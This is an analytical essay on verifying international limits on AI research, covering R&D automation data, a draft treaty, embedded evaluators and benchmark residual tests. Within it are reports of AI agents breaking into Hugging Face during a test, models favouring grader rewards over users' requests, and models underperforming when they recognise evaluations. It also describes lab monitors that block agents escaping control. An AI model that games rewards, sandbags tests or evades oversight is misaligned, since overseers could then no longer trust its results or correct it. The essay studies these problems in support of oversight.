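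Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, as measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. He calculates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He estimates the capability returns at 3.45 and the efficiency returns at 1.07; both must exceed 1. When he varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration, partly because his model omits experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on whether that compute is a bottleneck.

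Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want slower progress should target efficiency first, and at his central estimate, reducing the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent an acceleration. Governments could only bring about that reduction by restricting the research itself. A ban would be unpopular, because every company that serves customers has a commercial reason to make its models cheaper to run. It would also be hard to enforce, because a few engineers can do much of this work with very little compute.

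### Who does the research inside the laboratories

The models above need data that only the companies have, and some companies began to publish it in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines full recursive self-improvement as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor. Anthropic said there that it had not reached that point.

In September Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, a monthly measure of how much of the work of building its models AI does. It divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated each on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full automation). AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request and a person approves the result. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, the share of work that AI led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 12% in May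 and 26% in August, though no task was fully automated.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. These matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so the models were reasonable raters by that standard, but the low agreement suggests that the levels are hard to tell apart. The index also measures how the work is divided, not how fast it gets done.

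OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at list prices.

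These agents still needed a lot of help. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny share of the agents' output went into high-level planning. OpenAI recorded more experiments per researcher than ever before, but its compute had also grown considerably, so it could not attribute the increase to agents alone. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the new bottlenecks.

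Anthropic's models produce so much code that human review has become such a bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Amdahl's law describes how much a bottleneck limits the overall speedup. If AI does 90% of a project ten times faster and people do the remaining 10% at the old speed, the project takes 19% of the original time, so it goes about five times faster. Even if the AI took no time, the project could go only ten times faster.

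### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from outside evaluators. METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

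The benchmark evidence for an acceleration comes from Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, on which the company's best models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which had access to the training data, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Before METR's report, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had argued in May that the jump in benchmark results might come from an unusually large increase in training compute, but Todd did not have access to the training data.

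The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had also reported a speed-up, of at least 1.5 times, six weeks earlier. Someone who looked only at released models could still see one jump and otherwise steady progress. METR's estimate was higher partly because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

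The speed-up estimate is uncertain. It fell to 1.4 times when METR added other companies' models to the trend. Anthropic may have been partly catching up with its competitors, or those companies' earlier models may have been better tuned to the tests. Infobae also reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff who used the strongest internal model said they worked about 12 times faster, but METR regarded their answers as very weak evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the answers came from informal polls on the company's Slack.

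METR's result is also hard to apply to a compute agreement, because METR measured how much AI helps a company whose stock of chips is growing. Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before, but it kept growing, and so did the rest of its hardware. Nobody has yet tested what happens under the conditions an agreement would impose, where the AI systems doing the research improve while the chips stay the same. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view changed several times during the review.

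The data also fit a single jump in productivity as well as they fit a feedback loop in which each gain speeds up the next. In its November forecast, as Globaia describes it, the AI Futures Project calculates that 2027 would bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate if the present pace holds, and four to five years' worth if there is a feedback loop. Negotiators would want to know which case applies before they choose how often to revise a limit, because the difference is so large.

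### Measures that an agreement could require

Governments currently depend on the information companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls for better indicators and well-designed transparency rules. It also expresses doubt that any evidence could reliably predict or rule out an extreme acceleration in AI progress.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics covering how far AI has taken over research, how fast capability and safety research advance, and whether people can still supervise the work. The metrics are meant for companies, national governments and independent researchers. Several would also be useful to treaty inspectors, who would need to allow for the possibility that a laboratory might understate its automation.

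| Metric | What it could reveal | Problem for a treaty inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of R&D spending that goes to capital such as chips | Computers replacing paid staff | The share also rises when chips become more expensive |
| Distribution of compute | How much runs research agents, experiments and training | The laboratory labels the jobs |
| Number of researchers | Whether output grows without more staff | A laboratory can hire and automate at the same time |
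| Researchers' use of time | A shift from writing code to checking it | Accurate records require close monitoring of people |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still choose what to build and release | The laboratory decides which decisions count |
| Lists of what AI agents may do without approval | The formal limits on autonomous work | Practice may differ from the list |

Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is reliable and that the metrics should be considered together. They recommend that companies confidentially report to governments on compute distribution, capital share, high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI systems undermine human control. Governments could then publish industry-wide totals without revealing any one company's data.

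Staff surveys are easy to collect but less useful. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommends larger samples and more precise answer options for Anthropic's surveys. Under an agreement, the answers would be less reliable, because employees would know that a high answer could lead to restrictions on their work. Controlled comparisons, in which some researchers have AI help and others do not, would give better evidence, but laboratories would have to slow down some of their staff to run them.

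Publishing more could also help competitors. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This argument is self-serving, as he partly admits by also calling the information commercially sensitive, but it is probably true. Inspectors from a rival state would want the same evidence, and their government could use it to speed up its own laboratories.

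### Drafting for AI workers

An agreement that doesn't limit inference allows as many AI researchers as the available chips can run. Their use can grow quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A treaty that counts only training and experiments would have missed this growth. Drafters would have to either count research agents as research, which requires a way to distinguish their work from a customer's, or set a single cap on all the chips.

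Restricting only the newest model may achieve little. In August 2026 OpenAI required work on Astra, then its strongest model, to move to more secure research environments. In the following week the computing capacity allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. The restriction still mattered because the replacement work used weaker models, but total activity hardly changed.

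A waiting period before a new model is allowed to help with research, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes, acts more directly on the loop. If better software would otherwise produce a stronger generation of AI researchers every three months, a 90-day wait would roughly double the time between successive generations starting work. The laboratory could still use older models during the wait and make them cheaper to run, so the wait slows gains from capability more than gains from efficiency.

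Automation also weakens any plan that relies on keeping track of human experts, because AI workers need only chips. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes, so eight H100s at 40% of their peak speed could write 16,000 tokens a second, enough for 320 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. The realistic number may be several times smaller, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text and agents also have to read. Even so, a cluster that inspectors have almost no chance of finding could run a sizeable group of AI researchers.

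The bottleneck would be most severe for such a group, because every chip that runs an agent is unavailable for experiments. The group would also need a model that could do useful research with little human guidance, and OpenAI's intervention figures suggest that guidance was still important in mid-2026. For now, a covert project needs some skilled people, and a government could notice them or one of them could report the project. An agreement meant to last ten years should not depend on covert projects still needing such people throughout that time.

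If AI takes over all the research, chips may matter more than they do now. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which only compute limits the pace of progress. A country short of chips could not catch up by hiring talented scientists, because rivals with more chips could run more AI researchers of the same quality. A cap on chips would then limit the number of AI researchers as well as the experiments, although each improvement in software would still allow more AI researchers to run under the cap.

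Inspectors would also benefit, because AI agents do their work as text and commands that a computer can store. A human researcher can have an idea and tell nobody, and few countries would let a foreign inspector record everything their scientists say and write. Chan and colleagues point out that continuous monitoring would be neither practical nor socially acceptable for people but is feasible for agents, which produce far more detailed records of their work.

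Anthropic already monitors its agents for its own purposes. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. According to Globaia, one automated monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. Another reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which other programs select about 50 for human reviewers. These monitors look for agents that cause harm or escape control, but an inspector would need to look for forbidden research. The inspector would also have to trust that the laboratory had not run some of its agents on another platform without keeping logs.

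## Inspecting laboratories that declare their research

An inspector can use a laboratory's logs only if an agreement defines the work it forbids and gives somebody the right to read them. MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is meant to do both. Scher and colleagues propose halting progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades, but concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

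### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and at first they alone would sit on its Executive Council. Other countries would have a reason to join, because only members could keep buying AI chips, which they would use under supervision. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
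|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model older than the agreement | Forbidden |
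| Owning a cluster faster than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 18 days to complete 10²² FLOP, so hobbyists would not exceed that threshold by accident.

The article on research covers better ways to train general-purpose AI, decentralised training that could happen outside monitored facilities, better manufacturing of AI chips, and better chip designs. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. A Research Controls division, with a representative from every member, would sort the covered research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" work, which members could not fund, host, teach or publish. The draft calls both categories "restricted research", but Scher later used the term only for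 the banned part, which is simpler.

When a veto causes deadlock, researchers can keep developing a new method but can't use it in large training runs. If the technical body wants to ban a new line of research and China objects, the research stays legal. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can impose an urgent change alone, but it lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If the body wants to add a new technique to the approved list and China objects, nobody may use the technique in a run above 10²² FLOP.

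### Where restricted research begins

The draft restricts a training method if it would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed, but it doesn't quantify either term. Most of the component changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than a factor of 2. A lenient reading could allow each of these changes, and therefore their combined effect. The explanatory notes are much broader than the article, stating that the ban would have to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train".

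The exemption for applications is also hard to apply, because the same method often works in many fields. Adam, for years the standard optimizer for language models, first appeared in a 2014 paper that tested it on handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews. An inspector who judged that work by its stated application would have exempted it.

Safety research is even harder to separate, as the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback showed. Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, recently worked with OpenAI and found that as reinforcement learning proceeds, models can increasingly favour what their grader rewards over what users ask for. Researchers can only study this by examining models during the training that makes them more capable. A company that learns how its models satisfy the grader can build a better one, which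 would make the models safer and probably more useful.

The draft also leaves unclear whether it restricts research on running models more cheaply. Its definition of frontier methods excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, but its notes include better inference algorithms in algorithmic progress. Companies could keep serving their old models under the agreement, and their engineers would want to know whether they are allowed to make those models faster.

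### What inspectors could see

Scher listed 28 ways to verify research restrictions or make violations less likely. Twelve apply to declared laboratories and other organisations likely to do restricted research, and five apply to declared chips. The seven below are the most relevant to algorithms.

| Check | What the inspector sees | Precedent | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of research plans | A description of each project before it starts | Ethics boards and approval of drug trials | What the project will discover |
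| Automated code review | Warnings from an AI that reads code, experiment logs and research documents | Programs that look for bugs and security flaws | That it received all the code and judged it correctly |
| Resident auditors | The laboratory's daily work | Resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants since 1978 | What staff do outside their view |
| Signed attestations | Regular statements from several employees that no restricted research is active or planned | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which US executives certify company accounts | That the signatories are honest and well informed |
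| Records on request | Meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs | Access to facility records under the Chemical Weapons Convention | That the records are complete |
| Review of inference content | Warnings from programs that read prompts, answers and the use of software tools | AI companies' own filters against misuse | What happens on unmonitored chips |
| Review of training code | The methods used in training runs on monitored chips | Sharing of missile test data under the START I treaty | Whether new methods are in use elsewhere |

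The START I precedent comes from the draft treaty, and the others are in Scher's catalogue. Most of these precedents are imperfect fits. A resident inspector at an American nuclear plant works for the American government, while the draft would put Chinese auditors in American laboratories. Executives who certify accounts vouch for figures that an accountant can recalculate, whereas employees who sign an attestation under the treaty would vouch for the work of colleagues in other divisions, which they may know little about.

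The catalogue also includes restricting chips so that they run only approved models. The closest precedent is copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. It is also hard to prove which model is running, because many chips and programs are proprietary.

### Following a new optimizer through the checks

Suppose a declared laboratory still serves its old models and trains small medical ones, and one of its engineers finds an optimizer that halves the computation needed to train a language model. Real optimizers have started in small experiments. Keller Jordan published the Muon optimizer in 2024 after testing it on small models with eight H100s. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

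The registered plan would probably give no warning, because the engineer may have registered a project to make medical models train more steadily without knowing what she would find. Scher acknowledges that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. Registration mainly prevents accidental violations. It also makes deliberate ones harder to excuse, because the laboratory would have to explain why it ran experiments outside its plan.

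Code review is much more likely to detect the optimizer. The code is short, and a reviewing program could compare it with known optimizers. Scher suggests that the program report only its finding, for example that the code contains a novel training algorithm, so that inspectors don't have to learn how the algorithm works. They would still need proof that the program reviews all the code, and reason to trust its findings.

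A recent investigation is a reason for caution about that judgment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their report, which says these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An AI reviewer might do better at recognising an unfamiliar optimizer, because that is a narrower task than reconstructing what hundreds of agents did. But it would also have to avoid flagging so much harmless code that nobody reads the warnings.

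The engineer then tries the optimizer in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, which takes 16 H100s about four hours. The draft requires a report only for runs at least 100 times larger. If the chips are monitored, measurements of their power and memory use might show that they are training a model, which is legal at that size. The measurements would probably not show which optimizer the run uses.

If AI agents had invented the optimizer, a review of inference content might reveal it earlier than any other check, because the agents would have written down the idea and the code for testing it. Scher expects that companies could add AI research to the topics their filters already screen for with little trouble. Proving to a foreign inspector that the filters cover every relevant chip would be much harder, because agents need so few chips.

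Several colleagues have probably seen the results by the time the next attestation is due. Scher suggests five or more signatories from different divisions. A signatory who knows about the optimizer has to report it, refuse to sign or make a false statement. A resident auditor may also have heard about it. If a signatory or the auditor raises a suspicion, inspectors can request the experiment logs and find out when the tests began. Scher considers attestations cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

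The strongest check applies when the laboratory wants to test whether the saving holds in a larger model. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, inspectors from both countries compare all the training code with the approved list. The new optimizer is not on the list, so the run cannot start. The inspectors don't have to judge anyone's intentions or predict how much the method would help. Scher values this check highly because it would also keep a covert project from exploiting its secret findings on large monitored clusters. If the laboratory trained a model with the optimizer anyway, testers might find an unexplained gain in the model's abilities.

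The same review would be less likely to catch improvements in training data. Most of the gains in Patel and Han's experiment came from better data, and a training run on better text can use entirely familiar code. The draft also requires operators to let inspectors see the data. But Scher notes that methods for proving which data went into a model are not ready for use, and that negotiators may struggle to define an improvement in data.

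### Interviews with staff

Inspectors can also learn from the people who do the research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, and two use devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, through interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. These three could start soonest because they need no new technology, but their reliability is unclear.

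Inspectors would interview employees using a narrow set of agreed questions and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Under the draft treaty, the employee's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. Baker and colleagues would also let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, so that an engineer could notice if a project they know of is missing. Regular meetings between inspectors and staff would make it harder for a state to stop such an engineer from speaking.

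Interviews protect against concealment because many people would have to keep quiet. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. But these figures are for large models, and Baker and colleagues consider only rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three people could develop and test a new optimizer, so interviews are more likely to reveal its use in a large model than its discovery. As AI takes over more of the work, there will also be fewer people to interview.

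### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to let outsiders work inside their laboratories without a treaty. On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A treaty inspector who saw only finished models would likewise miss most research.

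Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

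Even the most open arrangement so far keeps customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture off limits. METR can study many risks without knowing a model's architecture, but an inspector looking for new training methods under a research agreement would need to know it.

Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

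OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a limited task:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people study for four months whether models try to undermine safety controls |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on the largest reinforcement learning run |
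| Transluce | A six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the task. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four firms seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good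 Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

Before the programme began, in October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of them said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, inspectors who rely on interviews would need employees to know in advance what they may say. The draft treaty forbids retaliation against people who report violations and makes confidentiality agreements unenforceable against them.

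Two of the working rules developed for these programmes would suit treaty inspectors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims. A treaty inspector could start from a laboratory's claim that it does no restricted research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Governments reading an inspection report would also need to know what the inspectors could not check, or they might assume a laboratory had committed no violations when the inspectors had lacked the access to find them.

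METR's review of Anthropic's internal data suggests that outsiders with good access can learn a lot about a laboratory's research. But Anthropic had invited METR and wanted the review to succeed. Nobody has tested an embedded evaluator against a laboratory that was trying to hide a discovery.

### Surveillance, science and secrets

These checks would give governments a great deal of power over researchers. Scher's catalogue includes monitoring software on work computers and, if that isn't enough, secure rooms where researchers may not bring their own phones. Under the draft, inspectors could also track where people with relevant skills work. Scher warns that bad actors could use such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and recommends automated checks that involve a human only when they find a possible violation.

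Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. This argument is strong only for someone who expects superintelligence soon. Baker and colleagues would limit intrusion by overseeing only large-scale computing, but that wouldn't work for research restrictions, because many experiments need so little computation.

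On the harm to science, Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they argue that allowing research would lead to more intrusive monitoring. If methods improve threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks to a third of its size each year, until it includes home computers. Starting from 16 H100s, it would take about four years to reach a powerful gaming computer with roughly a sixth of an H100's speed. At the 1.57-fold annual rate that Patel and Han measured in small runs, it would take about ten. The slower rate weakens the case for an immediate ban, though a sudden discovery on the scale of the Transformer could still shorten that time.

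Scher and colleagues hope the ban can spare other sciences, but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, partly because most people obey the law and investors avoid legal risk. The same caution would probably deter some legal research where the ban's boundary is unclear. To reduce the harm to researchers who lose their work, governments could pay them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists.

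Protecting secrets may be the hardest problem for inspections between rival states. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training facility, requires supervised and logged access, and allows less intrusive checks at sensitive military sites. But the technical body must pass everything it receives to both the American and Chinese governments.

This creates a problem even for an honest laboratory. The draft requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries to the Research Controls division. If the engineer with the new optimizer is American and reports it, China's government may learn that the optimizer exists and perhaps how it works. The US government would then have a reason to discourage such reports. The parties could agree to disclose only that a discovery was made, not the method, but then each would have to trust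 the other to restrict access to it.

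## Testing models for undeclared algorithmic advances

Inspectors who are not allowed to read a laboratory's code can still learn something about its methods by testing its models. If a model is stronger than expected from its declared training compute, the laboratory has either understated the compute or used better methods than outsiders know about. The test requires an accurate prediction, but such predictions are often wrong by a factor of five or more.

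### From declared compute to a predicted score

Inspectors would start with models for which they know the training compute, release date and benchmark results. They would fit a formula to these models, such as

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + g × years + constant,

where k is the benefit of more compute and g is the yearly gain from better methods. For a new model, they enter the declared compute and the date, and subtract the predicted capability from the measured one. The difference is called the residual. A residual of r is worth as much as multiplying the training compute by exp(r ÷ k).

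On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, k is 0.168 and g is about 0.30 points a year. Suppose a laboratory declares that it trained a new model with the same compute as a known model released a year earlier. Inspectors expect the new model to score 0.30 points higher, but it scores 0.70 points higher. The residual is 0.40, and exp(0.40 ÷ 0.168) is about 11, so the model performs as well as if the laboratory had used about 11 times the compute it declared.

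That answer is sensitive to k, which ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 depending on which family of Llama models is used to estimate it. The same residual implies a factor of 28 at the low end of that range and a factor of 7 at the high end. Estimating k and g together from all the models doesn't solve the problem. When Ho and colleagues tried this, efficiency appeared to grow 20-fold a year instead of sixfold. Developers trained their largest models late in the period, so a formula of this kind cannot cleanly separate the effects of compute and time.

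The right value of g also depends on the agreement. Under a ban on research, methods should stop improving, so inspectors can set g to zero from the day the ban begins. If research stays legal but laboratories must disclose it, inspectors have to allow for ordinary progress, whose rate is disputed. After one year, forecasts based on threefold and sixteenfold annual progress differ by a factor of about five.

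### How far honest models lie from the line

The most direct measurement of the scatter in compute efficiency comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which analyses the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The analysis controls for compute, release period and developer, so the remaining variation is mostly between models that the same company released at around the same time. Among ten major developers, models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is a factor of about 4.3. On a mathematics benchmark, the same gap was 186-fold, which implies a standard deviation of nearly a factor of 8 under the same assumption.

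Differences between companies, as large as 61-fold, add to this. Inspectors would therefore do better to compare a laboratory's new model with its own earlier ones. But if the laboratory had already used a secret method in those earlier models, the method would be part of the baseline and the test could not find it.

The study may overstate the scatter among the best models, because it includes many small models and uses one benchmark at a time. But large differences also occur at the frontier. According to Ho and colleagues, GPT-5, released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

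A factor of five is therefore a reasonable assumption for one standard deviation. If inspectors set the alarm at two standard deviations, a model has to perform as though it had 25 times its declared compute to trigger it. That is about 0.54 points on Ho's scale, which is nearly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or a year of progress at the frontier. The chance of catching a hidden advance can then be calculated from the bell curve. The last column of the table assumes that better measurement reduces the standard deviation to a factor of two.

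| Hidden gain in efficiency | Standard deviation 5-fold, alarm at 25-fold | Standard deviation 5-fold, alarm at 5-fold | Standard deviation 2-fold, alarm at 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9% | 38% | 34% |
| 10-fold | 28% | 67% | 91% |
| 30-fold | 54% | 87% | Over 99% |
| False alarms a year among 40 honest models | 0.9 | 6.3 | 0.9 |

If the alarm threshold is set at 25-fold, the test would miss most advances that matter. It would have only a 28% chance of catching a secret advance as large as the first reasoning models, which was roughly tenfold. Lowering the threshold to fivefold raises the chance to 67%, but inspectors would then investigate about six honest models a year, and each investigation could expose a laboratory's secrets to a rival state.

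Most alarms could also be false even with the stricter setting. If one model in 40 had an undeclared thirtyfold gain and the other 39 had none, about four alarms in ten would be correct. If the undeclared gain were threefold, one in ten would be correct.

Testing several models from the same laboratory would help, because a secret method probably benefits all of them, while accidental differences between models partly cancel out. Averaging the results of four models reduces a fivefold standard deviation to about 2.2-fold. With the alarm still set at two standard deviations, the chance of catching a tenfold gain rises from 28% to 80%. This works only if the models are reasonably independent, and four versions built on the same pretraining run would have most of their accidental differences in common.

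### Innocent reasons for a high score

A model distilled from a stronger one can show a large residual without any new method or false declaration, because its compute total leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate for this reason, but often couldn't tell from public information which models were distilled. For example, they thought OpenAI's o3 might have learned partly from GPT-4.5. As a check, an inspector could ask which models generated any of the training data and add their training compute to the total.

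Better training text has the same effect, but using it could itself violate the agreement, since some drafts restrict improvements in data as well as algorithms.

A model may also have reasoned for longer during the test, using computation that its training total does not include. Inspectors can deal with this better than with distillation, by giving each model the same allowance of tokens or operations per question and comparing it only with models tested under that allowance.

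Developers can also train towards well-known benchmarks, or accidentally include the questions in the training data. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing models' results on nine recent benchmarks for which leading companies had published scores and ten for which they had not. Models did slightly better on the first group, by 0.12 points, equivalent to about a doubling of compute, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that training towards benchmarks could contribute to an alarm but would seldom cause one alone. Inspectors could reduce the problem by writing new questions and keeping them secret.

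Finally, a company may have specialised in certain kinds of task. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted, and Gemini models did better on one that involves images. An inspector who tested only coding might mistake Anthropic's focus on coding for a hidden advance, so the test should cover many kinds of task.

### Models that score below their ability

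A laboratory could try to hide an advance by making its model do slightly worse on the test. It could submit a weaker version, restrict how long the model reasons, or train it to fail some questions when it recognises a test. If a model with a hidden thirtyfold gain scores one standard deviation lower, about half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the chance of an alarm falls from 54% to 19%.

The model might also underperform without its developer intending it. Scher writes that evaluators lack techniques that stay reliable as models become more aware of being tested, citing 2026 reports from Anthropic (on Claude Mythos Preview) and Meta's AI laboratory. A model that had learned that high scores lead to restrictions would have a reason to underperform, so inspectors could not assume that its answers showed its full ability. Recognising a test does not by itself lower a score, however, and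 might even lead a model to try harder.

With access to the weights, inspectors could train the model further on the kind of task it seems to fail, which may bring out abilities it did not show at first. They could also check that the tested model is the one the laboratory actually uses, and send questions through ordinary customer accounts, where a test is harder to recognise. Even with these checks, a normal score is weak evidence that a laboratory has no undeclared methods because, as Scher notes, nobody can yet prove that a model is unable to do something.

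### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

In January 2025, the public ran an informal version of this test on a Chinese model. DeepSeek had released V3, the model from which it built R1, in December. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. Pretraining took 2.664 million hours, adapting the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At $2 per GPU hour, the total cost was $5.576 million.

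For comparison, Meta had used 30.84 million H100 hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes that model's performance as comparable to V3's or worse. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted at the time by the software developer Willison, thought V3 looked stronger with about one-eleventh of the compute. After the release of R1 drew attention to DeepSeek's compute figures, many people suspected that the company had understated them.

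Some critics were objecting to how others used DeepSeek's published cost. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s and had spent around $1.6 billion on servers. TechSpot reported that the firm regarded the published cost as a very narrow portion of the total. DeepSeek had stated in its own report that the published cost excluded earlier research and experiments, so both numbers could be correct.

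*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, illustrates how much such a figure can leave out. To choose one setting for one stage of post-training, its developers tried four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That took about 37,000 chip-hours, seven times what DeepSeek declared for all of V3's post-training. A residual test can still work despite this omission, as long as the figures for the comparison models also cover only the final run.

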